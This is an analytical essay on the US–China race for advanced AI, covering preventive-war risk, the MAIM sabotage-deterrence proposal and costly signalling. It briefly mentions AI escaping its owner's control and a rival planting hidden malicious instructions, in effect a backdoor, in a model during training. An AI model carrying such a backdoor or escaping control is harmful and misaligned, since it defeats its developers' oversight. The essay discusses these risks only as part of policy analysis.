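The most direct study is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash. They considered three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to start a preventive war, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

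The framework that Jack Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 430* has four factors: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well a preventive attack would work, how bad its consequences would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. War is unlikely partly because several of these factors would have to favour an attack at once. Leaders who expect AGI to transform the balance of power may still doubt that bombing can stop it, and those who think it would work may not want to risk a nuclear war.

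Burdette and Demelash argue that the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first state's lead will last. Clark concludes that much depends on whether national leaders become convinced of AGI's importance. This puts anyone briefing them in an awkward position, because a government that fully understood what powerful AI might do could be better prepared for it but also more tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centres, which in the rule above lowers the chance that a strike would stop the project.

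Their most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-year example suggests why. A state that had just built AGI would be at the height of its power while its rival caught up, as in the first row of the table. A state about to lose the race would have to attack from a weaker position and rely on a guess about what AGI would do. An American adviser who worries only about a Chinese strike on an American laboratory may therefore overlook the greater danger, a strike by whichever country is ahead. The finding rests on reasoning about scenarios, since nobody has had a monopoly on AGI to defend. In one set of games about AI races, by contrast, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

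Analysts disagree about how suddenly AGI would change the balance of power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AGI to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Many of its benefits would also take years to appear, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. If so, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the other. In the two-year example, the declining state's chance of winning would then fall from 0.8 to 0.7 rather than to 0.1. Mazarr adds that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to see a moment of strategic defeat approaching, but concedes that one profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

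*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, gives another reason for doubt. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might sometimes fail. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's. That may make Chinese leaders slower to panic about an American lead.

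Many AI researchers expect faster change. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically once AI outperformed people at most tasks. They thought it might be more than ten times as fast within five years. Leaders who listen mainly to these researchers will expect their own power to fall much more steeply than leaders who listen to Mazarr.

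Formal models of the race can make conflict look almost inevitable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with the United States and China each choosing once whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Both economies grow most if neither sabotages, but each country does better by sabotaging regardless of what the other does, so both sabotage. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when Root also counts dangers that threaten both countries, such as losing control of the AI. These results follow from the values Root assigns to each outcome, so they are a warning about leaders who see the race in those terms but are not evidence that actual leaders do.

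### The Two Moonshots exercise

Would senior officials reason like this in a crisis? *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise designed to simulate meetings of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the participants had to recommend what the president should do.

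The participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support, saying its own system had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI. They had to judge whether either claim was believable before they could decide how to respond.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that might destabilise relations with China, and wanted a faster response than the government's normal procedures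 allow.

The participants received the same reports, so the split fits the second calculation, in which a change of belief reverses the answer. The speed that some of them wanted is also worrying, because normal procedures give lawyers, diplomats and sceptical intelligence analysts time to object, and a government that skips those procedures is more likely to act on a false alarm. But the exercise tested only what people would recommend to an American president, and Chinese leaders may have different fears and ways of deciding.

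### Whether fear of subjection would override caution

Some writers think this research underestimates fear. In their proposal for MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state facing a rival's superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors, and predict that it would act rather than wait. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war especially plausible if the leading state will not or cannot bind itself not to dominate the others.

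A defeated country can usually recover, but one under the permanent control of another may not. Suppose leaders therefore put the loss from domination at 400 instead of 100, and the other numbers stay the same. Bombing then becomes worthwhile once they believe the chance of domination is 10 per cent, rather than 40 per cent, and they might come to believe that on little more than rumour.

But the other numbers probably would not stay the same. A nuclear war could also end a country's independence for good, and if leaders put that loss at 400 too, their threshold would return to 40 per cent. Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might gamble if they thought they could stop the rival without "escalation to a general war that could guarantee the same fate", but that is hard to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons.

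Nuclear weapons also make domination less likely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think tank's review of the arguments about artificial superintelligence (ASI), shares Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike and adds that the target might notice the attempt and act first. It also considers the possibility that a leap in American capabilities might catch China by surprise. Such a leap would frighten Chinese leaders most, but it would also give them the least time to strike.

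According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, ignorance about AGI might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, but it might also discourage them from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear. The argument for expecting caution seems stronger overall, at least for bombing. It is weaker for covert sabotage, which leaders may think they can get away with, and it depends on leaders continuing to believe that their nuclear weapons protect them. If a government lost that confidence, even mistakenly, its past restraint would be a poor guide to what it would do.

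### Signs to watch

CNAS recommends that the US government find a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into building AGI and when AI systems pass important thresholds. This would help Washington judge how close a rival was to AGI, but not how close it was to attacking, which requires evidence about each number in the rival's calculation of whether to strike.

| What the rival's leaders estimate | Sign that they are moving towards a strike | Another explanation |
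|---|---|---|
| Whether AI brings dominance | Internal orders, as well as speeches, describe losing the race as irreversible | Officials want a larger budget |
| How sudden the shift will be | Leaders settle on a date or a single technical threshold | Ordinary forecasting |
| Whether a strike would work | Spies map the power and cooling of training sites, or hackers keep access to their controls | Routine preparation for war |
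| What a war would cost | The state disperses its own data centres, stockpiles chips and protects its researchers | It fears being attacked itself |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | Leaders break off talks and prepare for war over Taiwan | They are bargaining |
| How much time is left | A small group takes over decisions and bypasses the usual reviews | They are worried about leaks |

Public statements are the easiest of these signs to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Rendall and colleagues record that Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese analysts could take this as proof that Washington sees AI as decisive, or as a slogan from a president who is also negotiating with Beijing about AI.

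The CNAS report caused some confusion of this kind. It said that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, Washington should consider extreme actions, including preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, but it formally recommended only an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene. Yet OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting such strikes. An analyst in Beijing who saw only the headline might report that American opinion was shifting towards war. Before passing on such a sign, analysts should check who wrote the original, whether the writer has any authority, and whether the government has spent money or taken risks consistent with the statement.

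Each sign is weak evidence, because a state that only wants to protect itself would do many of the same things. Several signs within a few weeks would be more worrying, especially if the rival had just learned of a breakthrough. Analysts should also avoid substituting their own estimates for the rival's. American officials may be certain that they would never use AGI to dominate China, but China's decision to strike would depend on how likely Chinese leaders think that is.

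The estimate will often be a range. Suppose an analyst estimates that Chinese leaders would order a strike if they thought the threat they feared was at least 40 per cent likely, and that they currently put the likelihood between 15 and 50 per cent. The analyst cannot tell the president whether a strike is likely, but can say which new information would matter most. For example, if the leaders' belief rests on one mistaken report about an American laboratory, correcting that report may do more to prevent a strike than adding another layer of air defence.

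## Judging whether the threat of sabotage deters

A state that fears a rival's AI programme would usually prefer not to attack it. If the rival expects sabotage, it may decide that a bid for dominance is not worth starting. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, depends on this deterrent effect. An adviser has to judge how far to rely on it, because a government that trusts an empty threat may not learn that it has failed to deter the rival until the rival is about to succeed.

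### The argument and its supports

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state will see a rival's large lead in AI as a threat to its survival.
2. It can detect a project that would bring such a lead in time to act.
3. It can disable the project at a cost it is willing to bear.
4. Every government concerned knows all this.
5. Therefore no government makes the bid.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original proposal mixes a forecast with a recommendation. Delaney separates them in his later review for IAPS. The forecast is that governments will behave as the proposal describes without anyone advising them to. The recommendation is that they should try to, because the alternatives are more dangerous. Someone could reject the forecast and still accept the recommendation.

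Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect MAIM to stay stable by itself. Besides a shared escalation ladder, they propose putting large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer bystanders. They also want ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. Eventually, inspections would replace some of the spying.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. They reason that a rival that can spy on a project and disrupt it by hacking has less need to bomb it. But a laboratory that is open to foreign spies is also vulnerable to theft, and theft of the model weights could cause the kind of power shift that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

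### Would a rival's lead look like a threat to survival?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. In April 2025 they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If automated research were ten times as fast as human research, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the human pace.

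A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing model weights as sabotage because it also narrows the gap between rivals. That stretches the meaning of the word, and easy theft makes actual sabotage less likely, because a state that can copy its rival's model has less reason to damage it. Copying might not be enough for China, though, because it has fewer chips to run the model on.

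Leaders also have to believe that superintelligence is a danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's data centres or prepare attacks on them. That is probably true, but agencies prepare many attacks that political leaders never order.

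Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. One of his reasons for doubt is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, China might see no reason for sabotage until it was too late.

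### Seeing the bid in time

A state that threatens sabotage needs an observable trigger for carrying it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the most easily observed signs of AI progress are unreliable. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than the leading American ones, and senior US officials said it had surprised them.

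Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress in AI could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. The officials might instead miss a new model design and do nothing until China has won. China would also have good reason to spread false reports that make its programme look weaker than it is.

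China can see more of American AI development than the United States can see of China's. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to the state and operate in a society with fewer limits on surveillance. Chinese firms do publish many of their models, but outsiders cannot tell from a published model what a firm is training now. So the threat of sabotage might restrain Washington more than Beijing, although MAIM is meant to deter both.

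Hendrycks and his co-authors propose intelligence recursion as the trigger for sabotage. They think a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be visible and would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a red line works only if nobody can take the unwanted step without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both sides understand where it is. Recursion is hard to monitor because it may move too fast to catch. Even at a slower pace, it comes so late that a rival has little room for error. Companies cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better.

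There may also be no clear moment to detect. Suppose AI does 30 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, 60 per cent the next and 90 per cent the year after. No single increase looks like a bid for dominance. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step seems too small to fight over. This gradual shift may already be happening. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI agents had taken on a crucial role in engineering AI, and that this was arguably an early stage of the self-reinforcing cycle that MAIM's defenders want to deter. No government has publicly said that a line has been crossed.

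Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example, in which Russia is more careful with its aircraft and drones because it does not know which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot one down.

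A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but it does little to help the state making the threat decide when to act. That decision is hard because automation that rises gradually from 60 to 90 per cent doesn't happen on a particular date, as a blackout or an aircraft's intrusion does.

Inspections could help, but MIRI argues that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it cannot tell which projects are dangerous. It could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to give both sides a reason to accept inspections gradually. Ordinary spying could break the circle if it reveals enough about which projects are dangerous. It may do so while laboratories are badly protected, but it is less likely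 to as their security improves.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to see than recursion. But governments would then have to hold back AI in general, while MAIM would let most development continue.

### Stopping a project or only slowing it

MIRI's essay also casts doubt on whether sabotage can stop a determined state. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both programmes continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

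A delay matters if it is longer than the leader's head start. Suppose one country is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 18 months away. Sabotage that delays the leader by four months leaves it in front, but an eight-month delay puts it behind, unless the leader delays the rival by eight months too, restoring its six-month lead.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that if the punishment for racing is losing the project, a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose leaders value dominance at 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90% chance of ruining it. The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so they go ahead even though they will probably fail.

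Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. It would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Other states could also infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. In the example, if protection raises the cost of the project from 5 to 12, the expected gain becomes 0.1 × 100 − 12 = −2, and the leaders do not go ahead.

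Threatening wider harm would have a similar effect. If a sabotaged project also brought attacks that did the state 10 units of harm, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 100 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4. But this is deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate than making the project fail. Either result also depends on how much the leaders want to win. If they valued dominance at 200, they would go ahead in all of these cases. Cautious leaders might refuse a gamble with a nine in ten chance of failure even if the expected gain were positive, which counts in MAIM's favour.

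Sabotage becomes less effective as computing spreads out. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company could move its training to other sites or put data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, that rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, and that protecting everything would take time a racing state does not have. These are good reasons to think sabotage would hurt in the next few years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that it would not work for ever, because better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing needed for a given result, and sabotaging a few large sites does not stop those improvements.

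Sabotage can also work by creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious instructions in an American model during training, or just claim to have done so. Even if training finished on schedule, the Americans might then be afraid to use the model in weapons or intelligence work, where they would need it to gain a decisive advantage. The bluff might not last, however, because the developer could test the model or train another under tighter security.

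### What sabotage could cost the saboteur

MAIM's third premise also requires the attacker to accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy as Hendrycks and Khoja but reach the opposite conclusion. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If that warning deters rivals from attacking the power grid, it may also deter them from attacking American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja cannot easily treat the warning as proof that vague threats work while assuming that China would ignore it.

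China's other options are poor. According to IAPS, China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear, so American leaders might mistake a conventional attack on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly respond that a state does not have to destroy a whole industry to stop one project, but that response works only if the project is in a few places and the attacker knows where they are.

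Security that keeps thieves out could also block the mildest forms of sabotage, leaving a rival with worse options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to get much better at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, partly by using AI to find and fix their own security flaws. A rival would then have only missiles to threaten with, and might fire them at the wrong building because the project had moved.

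Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The threat is therefore most believable very late in the rival's AI development, when the attacker has the least time to carry it out.

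### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD work and check whether MAIM has each of them.

| What makes MAD work | The equivalent in MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI progress is gradual |
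| Radar and satellites give warning | A project may be hidden or hard to interpret |
| The victim knows who attacked | An attacker can imitate someone else |
| The victim's weapons survive the first strike | Nobody knows whether the means to hit back would survive |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail |
| Nuclear weapons do not act by themselves | AI might escape its owner's control |
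| Both sides understand the situation | Few people yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja reject much of the comparison between MAIM and MAD. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished, so MAIM does not need weapons that survive a first strike. They say it does not need attribution either, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They also ask less of MAIM than people ask of MAD, since it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify.

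They are right about retaliation, but they dismiss attribution too quickly. Elsewhere in the same reply, they argue that early, limited sabotage can itself warn a rival that it has gone too far. Anonymous sabotage can still slow a project, but it works as a warning only if the rival knows who did it, since otherwise the rival can hardly tell whose limit it has crossed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also likens MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by pre-emption. The comparison supports the paper's view that powerful states will attack threatening projects, but it doesn't show that the prospect of attack makes a state stop, since Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet and the United States eventually bombed its plants. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

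Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War did not become a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could gain by striking first, so leaders who received an ambiguous warning could safely wait. MAIM would keep each side permanently ready to strike first. In the earlier critique, he and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government searching the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough. If a state finished developing its AI before a rival attacked, it might also be able to block the attack, which would reward speed and secrecy.

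Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments would fear each other's breakthroughs even without MAIM, and that talks about red lines and inspections would calm them. This is a reasonable defence of the whole package, but it doesn't cover a government that announces the threat and leaves out the talks and inspections, which are slower and harder to arrange, because that would give its rival another reason to hide its AI work.

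### Does MAIM already exist?

Delaney reads the original proposal as claiming that MAIM is already the default. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that makes the case to a wider audience, predicts only that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

The stronger claim fails on the fourth premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that MAIM works only if the main players already believe in it. Mazarr sees little sign that they do. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and will stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest. No government has publicly adopted the doctrine. A government might have secret plans for sabotage, but these cannot deter rivals who don't know about them.

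Chinese officials are worried about American AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Fearing damage to power stations and networks falls short of saying that an American lead would end China's independence, or that China would sabotage a laboratory to prevent that. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up their AI incident channel. A state could talk while preparing sabotage, so the agreement does not prove that either has rejected MAIM, but neither has told the other which AI project it would attack.

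Most of the other objections show that MAIM would need maintenance, which governments could, in principle, provide by agreeing on a trigger, explaining their red lines and arranging inspections. The objection about delay is more serious, because negotiation would not turn a setback into a permanent stop. Even if governments maintained MAIM well, it would probably be temporary or come to rely on threats against targets other than AI.

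A temporary delay might still be worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it would give researchers more time to make advanced AI safe. But they also worry that a long standoff would encourage states to train AI systems to seek power over their enemies.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it will then resort to sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they do not measure how likely the threat is to deter. Delaney counts the second step only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so much of the 25 per cent covers cases in which China had to carry out the threat. The chance that both sides hold back without any sabotage needs a separate estimate.

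The physical conditions for MAIM looked better in 2025 than the political ones. Delaney described computing power as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". An adviser in late 2026 should recheck both judgements before relying on them, by finding out how many sites the rival's largest training run uses, whether the run could continue after losing one, and how long known intrusions went undetected. The answers will differ between companies, and a national count of data centres is a poor guide to them.

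### Whether to keep laboratories vulnerable

Delaney argues that the two sides of this dispute should want opposite security policies. People who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should favour remote data centres and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what is happening and has milder options than missiles. People who prefer the race should protect data centres, spread training across sites and promise severe retaliation for sabotage. The choice depends on how bad people think a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how people would feel about sharing the future with China.

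Some at RAND favour protecting AI projects because they want stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became steadier because each side's forces would survive an attack and it could therefore wait. Mazarr would combine resilience with assurances of restraint. Neither approach removes the fear that drives MAIM, since a rival that cannot sabotage a project may be more frightened of what the project will produce.

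Governments may not fully control how vulnerable AI projects remain to sabotage. An AI company has its own reasons to keep out criminals and competitors, and it will not stay vulnerable to Chinese intelligence because a theory of deterrence requires it. Unless Washington and Beijing arrange another way to see into each other's projects, ordinary security improvements could gradually remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

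## Sending a threat or warning that will be believed

A government that rejects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may still need to warn a rival away from its own laboratories. Because officials can bluff, they have to give the rival some reason beyond their words to think they are serious.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis used "signal" more narrowly than most later writers. He meant a statement or act, such as a diplomatic protest, whose meaning depends on a shared understanding. A dishonest state can send a signal as easily as an honest one. He contrasted this with an index, which observers believe is tied to a state's real strength or intentions and is therefore hard to fake. Examples include an intercepted order to a state's own hackers and the state's record of responding to earlier thefts.

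Indices are convincing only to the extent that the observer believes nobody can fake them. In 1944 the Allies built dummy equipment and broadcast false radio traffic to suggest that an army in south-east England was preparing to land near Calais. German analysts trusted this evidence because real armies produce the same signs, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais even after the landings in Normandy.

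If an American president threatened to punish the theft of AI models, Chinese officials would judge the threat by what the United States had done before. As of mid-October 2026, it had made loud accusations about distillation but had not put any Chinese company on the export blacklist for it. A new threat would have to overcome the impression that such accusations don't lead to punishment.

### What a signal has to cost

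A costly signal can make a threat or warning believable if a resolute state would send it and a bluffer would not, which is called the separating condition. Suppose being believed is worth 50 to a state that would retaliate and 20 to one that would not, because the resolute state cares more about the issue. A signal that costs either state 30 would then meet the condition, since only the resolute state would gain by sending it.

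| Cost of the signal | Net gain to the resolute state | Net gain to the bluffer | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 | Both |
| 30 | 20 | −10 | Only the resolute state |
| 60 | −10 | −40 | Neither |

If the signal costs 10, both resolute and irresolute states send it, so the rival learns nothing. If it costs between 20 and 50, only resolute states send it, so a resolute state should choose a signal that costs slightly more than 20.

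In practice the sender has to guess these numbers, and the rival's guess matters most. If Chinese officials think a bluffing American government would accept a loss of up to 40 to be believed, a signal that involves a loss of 30 will not convince them, even if they are wrong about this. Officials choosing a signal should therefore estimate how large a loss the rival thinks a bluffer would accept.

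A signal can also be informative even if some bluffers send it. If a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is resolute, and knows that every resolute state but only a quarter of bluffers would send the signal, then seeing it should raise the rival's estimate to 80 per cent.

### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (James Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make a threat costly. It can sink costs, which it bears immediately whatever happens later. It can also tie its hands, usually by making the threat in public, so that it bears costs only if it fails to carry out the threat.

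Suppose a leader who backs down in public loses 100, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival will test the threat. A leader who is bluffing gains 20 if the rival believes the threat and loses 100 if the rival tests it. The expected gain from bluffing is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10, so this leader makes no threat. A resolute leader would carry out the threat and so does not risk losing the 100. If the chance of a test falls to 10 per cent, the expected gain from bluffing rises to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, and if the rival never tests threats, a bluffer risks nothing.

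In Fearon's model, the rival decides for itself whether to test a threat. Leaders never bluff, whether they tie their hands (make it damaging to back down later) or sink costs (accept a loss up front). They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made it very damaging to back down may have to fight if the rival misjudges the threat.

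Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, added two kinds of cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Installment costs fall due over time, whatever the state does. The state pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some of the money later, depending on what it does.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example for a threat over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, with no refund | Publishing proof of a past theft, which exposes a secret intelligence source |
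| Tied hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Publicly promising sanctions on any government that steals model weights |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Signing a ten-year agreement to station air-defence crews at an ally's data centres |
| Reducible | Now, with a possible partial refund | Buying spare chips to keep training going if the rival hits back |

The spare chips are worth more to a state that means to retaliate than to one that is bluffing. A state that means to retaliate expects its rival to hit back, so it will probably use the chips. A bluffer would back down first and would have paid for chips it did not need. If the chips cost 60 and were useless afterwards, even the resolute state in the first example would not buy them. If it expected to recover 20, its net cost would be 40 and it would buy them.

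In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when low. This is encouraging for governments, since spare chips and better defences are useful anyway. But the participants were not government leaders, and a real rival might see the chips as preparation for an attack.

Evidence from real crises is hard to interpret because a costly signal nearly always arrives with other information. To avoid this, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) used three controlled experiments on sinking costs, and it reported gaps between senders and receivers. Officials should therefore not assume that a rival has noticed a sacrifice just because it was painful to make.

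### Whether voters punish empty threats

Tying hands works only if backing down hurts leaders. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost. Michael Tomz tested for it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using survey experiments on Americans. Everyone read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and it was higher still when the president had gone further before backing down.

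Later experiments suggest this result is less useful to leaders. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some of the disapproval comes from people who dislike the threat itself, not the failure to carry it out. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who explains a retreat by pointing to new information loses much less public approval. A rival that knows this will expect the president to use that explanation to back down, which makes the threat less believable.

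In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They reported that leaders avoid threats they cannot back out of, that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent, and that authoritarian governments do not see democratic politics the way the theory assumes. These findings are compatible with the surveys. Voters may dislike empty threats, but leaders who know this seldom make clear threats, so historians have few cases to find. Even so, an adviser should not expect Beijing to believe a threat just because an American president made it on television.

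Audience costs are probably weaker still for hidden attacks, because voters cannot see that someone has copied a file from a laboratory in California the way they can see an invasion. A president who does not want to respond can choose not to announce the theft. The threat would be harder for the president to abandon if the company had to disclose the theft, or if the law required a report to Congress.

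Promises are harder to make credible than threats. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it benefited the United States.

### Several audiences at once

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. It uses Quek's four kinds of cost in three case studies: military AI and autonomy, governments' commitments to AI that respects democratic values, and companies' decisions about releasing language models.

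The case studies show that a signal can do its sender more harm than intended. When the United States promotes democratic AI, it may alienate partners who do not share those values, and anyone who thinks it breaks its own rules may accuse it of hypocrisy. In another case, Anthropic held back its model Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable one. The case study treats the business Anthropic lost by waiting as an installment cost that showed its willingness to avoid a rush to release, but a competitor might have thought that Claude was not ready.

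The report also reached Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who may not have been part of its intended audience. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times reported that Altman complained that the report's criticism could harm the company.

CSET also warns that signals sent together may reinforce or contradict each other. If a government and its leading companies say compatible things, both are more believable. If a government made a threat over stolen weights, a company that publicly doubted the theft had happened could undo months of diplomatic work.

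### The November chip rule as a signal

The chip restrictions that the United States issued three days before the Shenzhen summit show how hard it can be to tell whom a government is addressing. Data centres abroad now need a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and to four South-East Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), with an exception for American companies there.

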